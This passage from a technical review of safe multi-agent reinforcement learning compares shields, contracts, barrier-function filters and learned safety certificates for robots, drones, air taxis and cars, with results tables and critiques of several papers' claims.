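Both designs by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require instant communication between the agents and their shields. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to turn a centralized shield into separate ones that need no communication during a run. Each agent receives its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of the agents' permitted actions must be safe. Each agent must also be able to work out its shield's next state from what it observes, without knowing what the others did.

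The algorithm starts with one safe joint action in each situation. It then goes through the agents' other actions one at a time, and adds an action only if every new combination is safe and leads to an identifiable next state. Suppose two robots are at a doorway that fits only one. The algorithm starts with both waiting. Allowing the first robot to enter is safe because the second can only wait. Allowing the second to enter as well would make a collision possible, so the algorithm rejects that action. The first robot now has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way, only because the algorithm considered its action first.

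The separate shields provably enforce the same safety rule as the original centralized shield. They permit as many actions as possible if the centralized shield already treats agents' choices independently and each agent can identify its next state. Otherwise, they may block more actions than necessary, but they always leave every agent at least one.

In the grid-world tests, which had two agents with five actions each, the centralized shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per state, and the separate shields permitted 22.07. These averages somewhat understate the loss where agents meet, because agents that are far apart rarely need restrictions. Most of the lost actions are in these meeting states, where losing them can delay the agents. Neither type of shield allowed a collision. Average returns were similar in most tests, but the separate shields had lower returns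 on two maps with random starting positions (80.3 instead of 88.4 on Pentagon, and 73.1 instead of 78.1 on SUNY).

A second test gave the agents momentum, so the shields had to act well before a collision. When agents could see each other's relative position but not velocity, unshielded teams broke the safety rule 34 times in 100 test episodes from a fixed start and 116 times from random starts. The shielded teams never did, because the shields inferred the velocity from successive positions. Here the separate shields also led to higher returns than the centralized one, at 82.8 compared with 70.9 from the fixed start. Permitting fewer actions doesn't always worsen performance, perhaps because agents learn more easily when they have fewer actions to choose from.

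Decentralizing the shield removes the need for agents to communicate, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents because the algorithm starts from a centralized shield. Even for two agents, that centralized shield had 71,130 states in the grid worlds and 170,348 in the test with momentum, before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable states.

The proof also depends on an accurate model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues report that several early versions of their models contained subtle but serious bugs. A shield built on such a model could permit collisions even though the theorem holds.

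All agents must also observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), by the same researchers, addresses teams whose members observe different things. Their *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for learning a shield when neither a model nor a safety rule is available in advance.

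### Promises between agents

At the doorway, the team may do better if a particular robot goes first. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the agents learn which arrangement works best. A contract gives every agent a promise to keep, such as "the second robot always waits," and the promises together must imply the safety rule. Each agent can then rely on the others to keep theirs. Without promises, a shield that has to be safe whatever the other robot does would let neither robot enter.

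When agents rely on each other's promises, the reasoning can become circular, with A's promise safe only because of B's and B's only because of A's. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this by ordering the agents so that each relies only on promises made by those before it. Adalat and colleagues allow circular promises but check the whole contract at once. Their program starts with all states of the environment, combined with a record of whether each promise has been kept so far. It removes every state in which an agent has broken a promise, and every state where no set of individual permissions keeps all possible next states among those that remain. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the contract is safe to use.

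Agents that follow such a contract provably never break the safety rule. They don't communicate during a run, but each agent has to know the current contract and observe enough to work out its own permitted actions.

During training, the team tries different approved contracts for blocks of episodes and increasingly uses those that bring the most reward. Switching contracts is safe because it happens only between episodes. The team can reach the highest reward possible under the safety rule if one of the approved contracts permits the best safe policy. There is no proof that the search will include such a contract or that the agents will learn that policy.

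In one of the six benchmarks, two agents can each hold a door open by standing on a plate while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The runner can never safely enter if the door holders might leave at any time, but it can go through if they commit to staying until it reaches the goal.

In three of the benchmarks, including this one, Adalat and colleagues found that no shield could enforce the chosen rule if each agent had to be safe against everything the others might do. In the other three, such shields worked, but agents using contracts earned more reward and came close to a centralized policy with a centralized shield. Shields that assume nothing about the other agents are stricter than Melcer and colleagues' method, which can give one agent the right of way, so the results don't show how much contracts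 improve on that method. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

Contracts make the agents independent during a run, but they still have to be checked for the whole team beforehand, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. The number of possible contracts also grows. With ten candidate promises per agent, three agents have 1,000 combinations and ten agents have 10 billion. In a benchmark with two cars following a third, Adalat and colleagues checked 12,001 combinations and approved 22. Their standard benchmarks had only two or three learning agents.

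## What happens when agents learn with a safety filter in place?

Pairwise filters fail mainly when several agents meet at once. A policy can learn to avoid such meetings, but whether it does depends partly on whether the filter runs during training.

The simplest procedure is to train the policy without the filter and add the filter afterwards, but then the policy can't learn how the filter will change its actions. In the flights by Choi and colleagues, a drone had to come within 0.2 m of a waypoint to pass it. Two drones that close to the same waypoint would be at most 0.4 m apart, which would break the 0.5 m rule, so the drones had to take turns. The policy trained without a filter hadn't learned to do this, which is why one drone missed its waypoint.

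The alternative is to run the filter during training as well. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) aim to raise the filtered system's reward and to prevent violations during training, provided that every episode starts in a safe state. They also expect the agent to need less experience, because it spends its time in safe states. The agent may come to depend on the filter, but this is harmless as long as the filter stays in use.

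In principle, training under a filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action would immediately take the state out of the largest safe set. If a policy never proposes such an action, the filter leaves it unchanged and it earns the same reward as without the filter. The filter makes any other policy safe by correcting its actions. The best reward under a perfect filter is therefore the best reward that any safe policy can earn.

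Real filters fall short of this. With α = 1, the barrier filter in the earlier head-on example starts to slow two robots at a distance of 2.5 m, even though they could stop instantly. For large teams, nobody can compute the largest safe set. Even under a perfect filter, the agents still have to find the best policy, and the filter can make this harder by limiting exploration and hiding differences between actions.

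### Less room to explore

Early in training, the policy is close to random. If several drones drift toward the same waypoint, the filter pushes them apart, and few reach it. The drones then get little evidence that the waypoint is worth approaching, and the policy may learn to keep them far apart. Choi and colleagues describe this loss of exploration as a main challenge of training under safety constraints.

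### Action aliasing

Suppose a robot that controls its velocity is heading for a stationary obstacle with a margin of 0.5 m and α = 1. The filter limits its approach speed to 0.5 m/s, so proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 m/s all lead to the same executed speed, an effect called action aliasing. The three proposals bring the same reward, so the agent can't learn which of them is better.

The filter's effect on learning depends on where it sits in the calculation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf et al., 2025) examines this choice for agents that learn alone. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic estimates the return of each proposed action and has to learn the filter's effect indirectly. In the example, its estimate should be the same for all proposed speeds above 0.5 m/s, which gives the policy no reason to change. However, some randomly varied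 proposals may fall below 0.5 m/s and show whether going slower is better.

If the filter counts as part of the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action, and the update follows the chain rule:

effect of the proposal on the return = (effect of the executed action on the return) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action)

The last factor is 1 below 0.5 m/s and exactly 0 above it, so above that speed the update vanishes even if the critic has correctly learned that 0.2 m/s would be better. An advantage of this arrangement is that the learner receives updates only for the parts of its proposal that matter. If the robot proposes 1 m/s toward the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter changes only the forward speed, and the sideways speed still receives a normal update. Two constraints that restrict a robot in different directions can fix its whole velocity in the plane, and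 then no part of the proposal receives an update.

In a team, aliasing can also hide which agent caused a correction. In the earlier example, two robots were 1.3 m apart. One proposed to move at 1 m/s and the other to stand still, and the joint filter made the second back away. The filter would produce exactly the same motion if they proposed 1.1 m/s and 0.1 m/s toward each other.

Markgraf and colleagues stress the importance of counteracting aliasing for both deterministic and stochastic policies. One remedy is a penalty based on the size of the correction. Choi and colleagues identify this as the main penalty in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' method. In the obstacle example, a proposal of 1 m/s would incur a larger penalty than one of 0.6 m/s, so the proposals would move toward 0.5 m/s. But this method penalizes every correction, even when relying on the filter would do no harm.

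Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own behavior have to store the proposed action. Algorithms that can learn from other behavior may instead store the executed action, as if an expert had chosen it. This avoids crediting the proposed action with the result of a different one, but the data then contain no examples of actions that the filter would reject.

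### How Layered Safe MARL trains its policy

Layered Safe MARL, a method from Choi and colleagues, trains agents to avoid crowding together and uses a filter to handle the encounters that remain. Its policy builds on InforMARL, an existing method in which a graph neural network combines information from all neighbors within sensing range. The same network works for any number of neighbors, so a policy trained with four drones can control eight. During a run, the pairwise filter corrects each agent's action for its most urgent neighbor only.

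The reward guides each vehicle through its waypoints. For drones, it compares the current velocity with a preferred velocity around the waypoint. Air taxis can't turn on the spot, so their reward uses the shortest possible time to reach the waypoint from the vehicle's current position, heading and speed. This helps a taxi that has missed a waypoint learn to fly a full circle and try again.

To protect exploration, the first half of training has no filter and no safety penalty. The filter then starts with a safety distance near zero, which grows to its final value as training continues. The conflict radius grows with it. The agents therefore learn to reach their goals before they adapt to the restrictions.

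In this second half, an agent pays a penalty when two or more neighbors are inside its conflict radius r_c:

penalty = Σⱼ max{0, r_c − dⱼ} × max{0, −pⱼ·vⱼ}

Here dⱼ is the distance to neighbor j, pⱼ its relative position and vⱼ its relative velocity. The last factor is positive only if the neighbor is getting closer. With r_c = 1 m, two neighbors that are 0.8 m away and approaching head-on at 0.5 m/s add 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 each, for a total of 0.16. The penalty discourages crowding rather than closeness itself. It would be zero with only one of these neighbors, because the pairwise filter can handle a single neighbor.

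### Which parts of the training matter?

Choi and colleagues trained nine variants for the same number of steps and tested each in 100 simulated runs, 25 for each of four random seeds. The first test scenario repeated the training conditions, with four drones and two waypoints each. The second had six drones with three waypoints each, two of them shared, and the third reproduced the three-drone flights. In the table, "waypoints" is the average number each drone reached, and "crowding" is the share of the data in which several agents were within the conflict radius.

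| Training | 4 drones: waypoints / crowding | 6 drones: waypoints / crowding | 3 drones: waypoints / crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 1.62 / 8.7% | 2.11 / 21.9% | 2.14 / 16.2% |
| No filter, penalty on violations | 1.67 / 7.1% | 2.06 / 19.7% | 2.40 / 16.0% |
| No filter, crowding penalty | 1.76 / 6.6% | 2.26 / 19.7% | 2.41 / 14.9% |
| Filter from the start, no penalty | 1.58 / 7.2% | 2.20 / 17.1% | 2.17 / 13.4% |
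| Filter with curriculum, no penalty | 1.75 / 5.3% | 2.33 / 16.9% | 2.78 / 11.8% |
| Same, penalty on violations | 1.67 / 5.9% | 2.27 / 17.0% | 2.42 / 15.0% |
| Same, penalty on leaving the pairwise safe set | 1.71 / 5.3% | 2.32 / 15.8% | 2.54 / 11.2% |
| Same, penalty on corrections | 1.26 / 2.7% | 1.74 / 6.9% | 2.20 / 8.6% |
| Same, crowding penalty (full method) | 1.78 / 5.4% | 2.42 / 15.1% | 2.71 / 10.8% |

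All nine variants flew with the filter during these tests, and the only safety violations occurred in some runs that started with drones already too close together. The differences in waypoints therefore come from training.

Introducing the filter gradually made the clearest difference. Drones trained with the filter from the start reached about as many waypoints as those trained with no safety measures. With a curriculum that phased the filter in, they reached more in every scenario, and in the three-drone scenario the average rose from 2.17 to 2.78. Both variants ended up with the same filter, so this result supports the concern about exploration.

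The penalty on corrections, the remedy for aliasing, had a very different effect from the crowding penalty. It led to the least crowding in all three scenarios, but agents reached 28% to 29% fewer waypoints than with the full method in the first two, the fewest of any variant, and 19% fewer in the third. Since the filter already kept every variant safe, most of this lost performance was conservatism. Choi and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

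The crowding penalty itself had little effect on drones. Compared with the same training without a penalty, it raised the number of waypoints slightly in two scenarios and lowered it in the third, but these differences are small compared with the spread across runs of about 0.2 waypoints. The paper's claim that training with the filter improved every measure isn't quite true. With the crowding penalty and four drones, for example, average travel time was 17.73 seconds without the filter and 17.81 seconds with it.

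### Eight drones, three real drones and busy air corridors

In a separate test, Choi and colleagues trained their method and two others with four drones, then compared them. They gave DGPPO, which learns its barrier function from experience, the same 10 million environment steps as their method. The other was the conventional barrier filter mentioned earlier, which uses an exponential barrier function. In the test with eight drones, starting positions and goals lay on two parallel lines in random order.

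Only the full method had no near-collisions in this test. With DGPPO and with the exponential barrier filter, drones were too close in about 9% of the recorded data, though the figure for the exponential barrier filter varied widely between runs. The full method and DGPPO reached every goal, and the exponential barrier filter reached 93%. The comparison favors the full method in one respect, because its filter uses an exact model of the drones, while DGPPO learns without one.

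The full method also showed a benefit with real drones, taking about half as long in the hardware flights. But the paper reports only one time for each policy, and one missed waypoint can account for most of the difference. In simulations of the same scenario, the full method averaged 16.91 seconds over 100 runs, while the variants trained without a filter averaged 18.44 to 19.08 seconds. A typical saving may therefore be closer to 10% than to 50%. The hardware flights also didn't test onboard sensing, because a motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a single laptop ran all three policies.

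Air taxis benefited more. Choi and colleagues simulated peak traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area with a required separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 m). In one scenario, eight vehicles from different routes merged into one corridor. In the other, 16 vehicles flew through two crossing corridors. The researchers ran each policy 25 times per scenario.

| Training | Merging: mean travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: mean travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
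|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| Filter with curriculum, no penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Full method | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. The crowding penalty was important here, probably because an air taxi can't stop to let others pass. Training with the filter but without the penalty made the crossing faster but more than doubled the near-collisions. The full method had about as many near-collisions as the policy trained without any safety measures, so in the crossing it improved speed but not safety.

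Near-collisions did not reach zero in either scenario. The pairwise proof doesn't cover these scenarios, where vehicles may respond to different neighbors or enter a leaky corner. The one-second interval between air taxi commands could also contribute, since two taxis flying head-on at 57 m/s each get 114 m closer in that time. The results don't show which cause was responsible.

The safety figures also rest on few events. If the data contain one record per vehicle per second, the 25 merging runs under the full method produced about 90,000 records, and 0.021% of that is about 19 records. Two vehicles that stayed too close for ten seconds in a single run would account for all 19.

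### Learning to choose driving skills

In Layered Safe MARL, the policy proposes an acceleration and the filter corrects it. In another design, the policy chooses only what an agent should do next, and a controller with built-in constraints works out how to do it. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated car five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down, and changing lanes to the left or right. A high-level policy, trained for the whole team, picks a skill for each car based on that car's own observation. Each skill runs until it achieves its aim or times out, and cars can switch skills at different times.

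At every step, a quadratic program turns the skill into steering and acceleration, subject to barrier conditions for nearby cars, obstacles and road edges. The program allows deviations from the skill's target speed or heading but penalizes them. A second learned policy sets the program's parameters, including the gains, the weights of the aims, and the size and shape of the safety zones. During training, gradients pass through the program, so the constraints are part of the policy.

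Learning the gain avoids part of the aliasing problem. In the obstacle example, the executed speed is αh whenever the filter intervenes, so proposing 1 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s changes nothing, but raising α from 1 to 1.2 raises the speed from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. The learner can therefore still find out whether going faster or slower would be better. Aliasing remains a problem for the high-level policy, because speeding up and cruising can lead to the same motion when another car is just ahead.

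The safety theorem of Ahmad and colleagues follows directly from the barrier proof. If every constraint holds when it first applies, and every action satisfies the barrier conditions, the cars stay safe during training and afterwards. The theorem assumes that the program always has a solution within the limits on steering and acceleration, which isn't certain when several cars are close. It also assumes an accurate model, but the experiments used a simplified model of a car for the constraints and a physics engine for the actual motion.

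Ahmad and colleagues tested their method in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with new cars entering as others left. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. Using five random seeds, they compared their method with four learning methods that had collision penalties but no filter. The table shows success rates for the main version of HMARL-CBF and for a variant that chose skills at random but kept the constrained controller.

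| Road | Cars in training | Best method without a filter | Constrained controller, random skills | HMARL-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 68% | 99% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 65% | 99% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

Methods with a safety filter do much better than methods without one, and stronger penalties didn't remove the advantage. In the bottleneck, Ahmad and colleagues raised the penalty to five and ten times its usual weight. One competing method succeeded 9% of the time at the usual weight, 58% at five times that weight and 18% at ten times. No competing method exceeded 75% at any weight.

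The gain in speed is less uniform than the paper claims. The paper divides each method's average time by its success rate, so methods that crash often score worse. In the roundabout, the best competing method still scored 333 time steps, compared with 403 for the main version of HMARL-CBF. Only one of the four HMARL-CBF versions was faster, at 326.

The theorem implies that any choice of skills should be safe, so choosing them at random should cause delays but no crashes. But 6% to 35% of cars failed when skills were chosen at random. The paper doesn't report how many of these cars crashed and how many got stuck, so its success rates don't measure safety. Some failures appear to be safety violations. With lanes 3.25 m wide instead of 3.5 m, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90% because cars got stuck or hit the edge of the road.

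Learning the parameters also mattered. With parameters fixed at the ends of their permitted ranges, no car succeeded on four of the five roads, and 52% succeeded in the merging task. The comparison is harsh, since an engineer would have chosen more moderate values, but it shows that barrier conditions alone aren't enough to get cars to their destinations.

### Learning to choose subgoals

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* presents HMM, a method that keeps the lower level of control fixed during training. Every eight time steps, the learned policy gives each agent a nearby target position. A simple controller computes an acceleration toward that position, and a formula then adjusts the acceleration to keep the agent safe. Because these steps are fixed, the same target positions always have the same effect in a given state. In HMARL-CBF, by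 contrast, the effect of a skill changes as its parameters change.

The formula adds a variable μ for each constraint and keeps it equal to the margin h. The variable can change only at the rate

dμ/dt = a(μ)w

where a is an increasing function with a(0) = 0, and w is an extra input with limited size. As μ approaches zero, its permitted rate of change also approaches zero, so μ never becomes negative. Since h equals μ, the same is true of h. If w is never below −c, then dh/dt ≥ −c·a(h), which is the general form of the barrier condition.

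The controller calculates the agent's action and w together. It cancels any change in h − μ that the current motion would cause, corrects small numerical errors, and then adds the part of the proposed action that keeps h equal to μ. In the simplest case, with one robot that controls its velocity and one obstacle, this projection turns a proposed speed v into

v × a²/(1 + a²)

The robot drives at 90% of the proposed speed when a = 3, at 50% when a = 1 and at about 1% when a = 0.1. A barrier filter would leave low speeds unchanged and cut all higher ones to the same limit. The projection instead scales every proposal, so different proposals still lead to different actions. But in this simple form it also slows a robot that is backing away from the obstacle, which a barrier filter would not do.

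The calculation needs no quadratic program, which makes training much faster. On the same graphics processor, 200,000 training iterations would take an estimated 9.4 hours with this controller and 136.8 hours with a barrier filter that solves a quadratic program at every step.

For teams, the theorem assumes that each agent starts safely, can observe the positions and velocities of all relevant neighbors, and has an action within its physical limits that satisfies the equations. The margin includes a braking distance that grows with the speed of approach, so the margin's rate of change also depends on the neighbor's current acceleration. Observing positions and velocities doesn't provide this acceleration, so the stated assumptions don't fully support an exact calculation of that rate. Jankovic and Santillo's agents had the same problem when they treated their neighbors' accelerations as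 zero.

The experiments covered six navigation tasks with three agents. The paper compares HMM with DGPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and versions of InforMARL with different penalties, and reports that HMM had the best safety and success rates. Success requires an agent to reach its goal and stay safe throughout. A further test replaced the learned subgoals with the final goals but kept the safe controller:

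| Task | Safe controller alone: safety / success | With learned subgoals: safety / success |
|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread: cover goals in any order | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| LidarLine: spread out along a line | 96.9% / 48.2% | 99.7% / 85.8% |
| LidarTarget: reach assigned goals | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |
| LidarBicycle: assigned goals, car-like steering | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
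| LinearDrone: simplified drones in 3D | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |
| CrazyFlie: realistic drones in 3D | 98.6% / 94.9% | 99.9% / 99.2% |

Learned subgoals helped a lot in tasks where agents had to divide the goals among themselves. In LidarTarget, where each agent had its own goal, they raised success by only about one percentage point, and more than a quarter of the agents still failed. Safety also improved in every task, even though the low-level controller was the same. In LidarSpread, the share of agents that broke a constraint fell from 2.4% to 0.17%. A likely reason is that better subgoals keep agents out of crowded states, where the theorem's assumptions fail.

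The paper attributes the remaining violations to several such failures. The proof assumes continuous time, but the controller acts in discrete steps, and its estimates of neighbors' states contain errors. The controller considers only the three nearest agents or obstacles, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety from the others. Even three can be too many, because an agent moving in a plane has only two control inputs. Still, safety rates stayed close to 100% in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size.

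### A claim of zero violations

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, return to adding safety after training. They first train a policy for the task alone with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, and then freeze it. A second network learns a correction, which the system adds to each action the policy proposes. It is trained to imitate the solutions of a barrier filter's quadratic program, so the agents don't have to solve the program during a run.

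According to its abstract, the method in this short conference paper consistently achieves zero violations and matches or surpasses existing methods in performance. The results don't support the safety claim. The only task is a modified version of Simple Spread, a benchmark in which agents must cover a set of landmarks. They must also stay at least 0.18 units apart and away from the edge of the area.

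The corrected policy had a reported violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the original policy, 8.4% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2.3% for MACPO. MACPO was slightly safer on average, although the difference is smaller than the spread in the results. The corrected policy covered 82.9% of landmarks, compared with 84.8% for the original policy and 72.7% for MACPO. The correction is a good compromise between safety and performance, but it is not a hard constraint because some violations still occur.

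Even the meaning of the violation rate is unclear. Deng and colleagues define it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which would give 17.1% for their method, but they report 3.3%. The reported numbers must come from some other definition.

Deng and colleagues' theoretical claim has a similar gap. They argue that agents that start safely will remain safe if training minimizes a penalty for breaking the barrier condition. But training minimizes the average penalty over sampled states, and the barrier proof requires the condition to hold in every state the agents reach. Nothing checks the learned correction, whereas a filter that solves the quadratic program enforces the condition for each action before the agent carries it out.

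## Can the safety certificate itself be learned?

A safety filter needs a valid barrier function, and for some tasks nobody knows how to write one down. For example, three robots inside a box may have to push it to a goal without touching each other. Their motion depends on contact forces that have no simple formula. Each robot senses only what is nearby, and its neighbors change as the team moves. The obvious choice for h, the distance between two robots minus the permitted minimum, often fails because it doesn't include how hard the robots can brake.

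A neural network can learn the barrier function from simulated runs instead. It turns an agent's observation into a number h, and training adjusts the network until h behaves as a barrier function should. But as with Deng and colleagues' learned correction, training covers only some of the states that a proof has to cover.

### Training a barrier function together with a policy

*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a barrier function h and a policy together. Each agent computes h from its own state and the states of its neighbors. The paper proves that the team stays safe if every agent starts with h at least 0 and always satisfies the barrier condition, so no central controller is needed.

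Training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

- max{0, γ − h} at starting states, where h should be positive
- max{0, γ + h} at states where agents are too close, where h should be negative
- max{0, γ − (dh/dt + αh)} at states where h is at least 0, where the barrier condition should hold

The margin γ is 0.01. If two agents are too close but the network outputs h = 0.2, the penalty is 0.21. If dh/dt + αh is −0.05 when it should be positive, the penalty is 0.06.

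The last penalty depends on both networks because dh/dt depends on the agents' actions, so training can reduce it by changing either h or the policy. This requires a model of the dynamics to calculate how each action affects the next state. Another term keeps the policy's actions close to those of a reference controller, a conventional controller that steers toward the goal and ignores collisions.

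The number of neighbors an agent has changes during a run, but an ordinary neural network needs inputs of fixed size. Qin and colleagues therefore compute a list of features for each neighbor and keep only the largest value of each feature. The result has the same length for any number of neighbors and doesn't depend on their order. They trained with eight agents and tested with up to 1,024.

During a run, the system also checks whether each proposed action satisfies the learned barrier condition, and adjusts the action step by step if it doesn't. Qin and colleagues found that their agents were safer than those of the competing methods, particularly in teams of 32. But they acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete safety, because a condition that holds on all training samples may fail in a new state.

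Their safety rate is also more lenient than the usual one, since it measures the share of time that agents spend in safe states.

### One function for any number of neighbors

A neighbor that enters sensing range can make h jump. Training estimates dh/dt from the change in h between two time steps, so a jump from 0.10 to 0.07 within 0.03 seconds looks like a fall of 1 per second. The barrier condition then appears violated even if the new neighbor is no threat.

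Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, addressed this with graph attention. Their graph control barrier function (GCBF) combines information about the neighbors of agent i as a weighted sum:

qᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(zᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ describes neighbor j relative to agent i, f is a learned function, and wᵢⱼ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Another network turns qᵢ into h. During training, the weights of neighbors near the edge of sensing range fall almost to zero, so h hardly changes when one of them enters or leaves that range.

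Training for this first version of GCBF required h to be positive in every state without a collision, including states from which a collision is unavoidable. This conflicts with the barrier condition, because a function that is positive in such a state and satisfies the condition from then on cannot become negative at the collision, as it must.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, removed this conflict by changing how they label the training states. From each sampled state, they follow the latest policy for T steps, usually 32. They label the state as safe only if the agent has no collision during those steps, and as unsafe only if it is already colliding. They leave the other states unlabelled. With T = 4, the safety rate dropped because many labels were wrong. With T = 64, after the usual amount of training, every agent stayed safe and 98% reached their goals.

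The other conflict was between safety and following the nominal controller, which plays the same role as Qin and colleagues' reference controller. GCBF's training penalized every deviation from this controller, even when the controller was driving into an obstacle. A small penalty made the policy overcautious, and a large one made it unsafe. In GCBF+, the policy instead learns to imitate a barrier filter's correction of the nominal action. The corrected action already satisfies the condition for the current h, so in principle the policy can match it exactly and satisfy the condition too.

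Together, these and other changes raised the success rate from below 10% to above 55% in complex tasks with nonlinear dynamics, and from about 20% to above 95% in two-dimensional tasks with crowded obstacles. An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal without a collision. After training with eight agents and eight obstacles, GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GCBF+ with hand-made barrier functions. With a gain of 0.1, the decentralized hand-made filter was about as safe as GCBF+, but fewer agents reached their goals. With a gain of 1, the agents often hit their control limits and became less safe. At least some of the performance lost at the lower gain was therefore due to the hand-made barrier's conservatism.

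GCBF+ is still somewhat conservative. With more agents in the same space, fewer of them reached their goals, while nearly all agents trained with InforMARL and a collision penalty still did, though less safely. A likely reason is deadlock, because GCBF+ stays as close to the nominal controller as safety allows, and that controller can't find a way around other agents.

GCBF+ also proves that if one function h satisfies the barrier condition in every possible neighborhood, it keeps a team of any size safe, whether it has eight agents or 1,000. But the theorem doesn't show that a function learned in sparse neighborhoods also satisfies the condition in crowded ones. In the two-dimensional tests, agents were 0.1 units wide and sensed others within 0.5 units, so nearly 90 neighbors could fit within an agent's range without touching. An agent trained in a team of eight never has more than seven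 neighbors during training.

### How DGPPO derives a certificate from its own policy

GCBF+ needs a model of the dynamics and a nominal controller that can already reach the goal. DGPPO needs neither, because it learns the task by reinforcement learning and derives its barrier function from the policy.

Suppose all agents follow a fixed policy μ from state x. Let V(x) be the smallest margin h that will occur from then on:

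V(x) = min over k ≥ 0 of h(xₖ), starting from x₀ = x

This resembles the reachability value function, but assumes that agents follow μ instead of avoiding each other as well as possible. The smallest margin over the whole run is either the present one or the smallest one after the next step, so

V(x) = min{h(x), V(x′)}

where x′ is the next state under μ. It follows that V(x′) is at least V(x). The discrete barrier condition requires less than this:

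V(x′) ≥ (1 − a) V(x)

with a gain a between 0 and 1. When V(x) is at least 0, the right-hand side is no larger than V(x), so μ always satisfies the condition. V is therefore a valid barrier function, whatever the dynamics. Limits on the agents' actions cause no difficulty either, because μ already respects them.

The certificate covers only the states from which μ stays safe. If a drone moving at 1 m/s is 1.5 m from a wall and its policy brakes at 0.25 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop, so V is negative. With full braking at 0.5 m/s², it stops after 1 m and V is 0.5 m. As the policy learns to brake harder, V becomes positive in more states. The gain allows such changes because a new policy only has to keep V from falling too fast and can otherwise differ from μ.

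The proof needs a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same situation. Policies in training usually act partly at random to explore, which can make the certificate wrong. If half the runs from a state have a worst margin of 0.4 and the other half −0.2, a network trained on both predicts the average of 0.1. The state then looks safe even though half the runs include a violation. DGPPO therefore simulates two sets of runs. In one, agents explore at random and learn about the task. In the other, they always take their most probable action, and these runs train V. This doubles the data needed for each update, but when Zhang and colleagues trained V on the random runs instead, both task performance and the safety rate got worse.

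### Switching between the task and safety

DGPPO improves the policy by measuring how far each step breaks the barrier condition:

c = max{0, (1 − a) V(o) − V(o′)}

where o and o′ are an agent's observations before and after the step. With a = 0.3 and V(o) = 0.10, the next value has to be at least 0.07. If it is 0.08, c is 0 and the update makes the action more or less likely according to its effect on the task. If it is 0.05, c is 0.02 and the update ignores the task for that step and makes the action less likely. A factor ν sets the strength of this safety correction. All of this uses observed transitions, so it requires no model of the dynamics.

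An earlier method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, switches the whole batch from improving task performance to reducing violations. A batch in DGPPO contains 16,384 samples, so a single violation would discard the task information in all the others. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the policy was safe but had a much higher task cost. In another variant, steps that more than satisfied the condition could offset violations, and the resulting policy was unsafe.

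Zhang and colleagues prove that updates for the task don't interfere with updates for safety if the policy has separate parameters for every state. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice, because a neural network shares its parameters across states. To put more weight on safety toward the end of training, they start with ν = 1 and double it halfway through and again after three-quarters. In a longer test with ν fixed at values from 1 to 6, larger values slowed learning, but the final task cost was the same.

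### A certificate based on local observations

DGPPO's certificate also uses graph attention, so it can handle a changing number of neighbors. The theorem requires a neighbor's weight to be zero at distances of R − 2d or more, where R is the sensing radius and d is the farthest an agent can move in one step. The distance between two agents can change by at most 2d in a step, so any neighbor entering or leaving sensing range is at least R − 2d away and has no effect on the certificate.

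This works only if agents are slow compared with their sensing radius. In the navigation tasks, the sensing radius R was 0.5 units and a time step was 0.03 seconds. At the maximum permitted speed of 10 units per second, d would be 0.3 and the outer zone would include every neighbor. But agents that started from rest stayed well below this speed during a 128-step run, because they could accelerate at no more than 1 unit per second squared.

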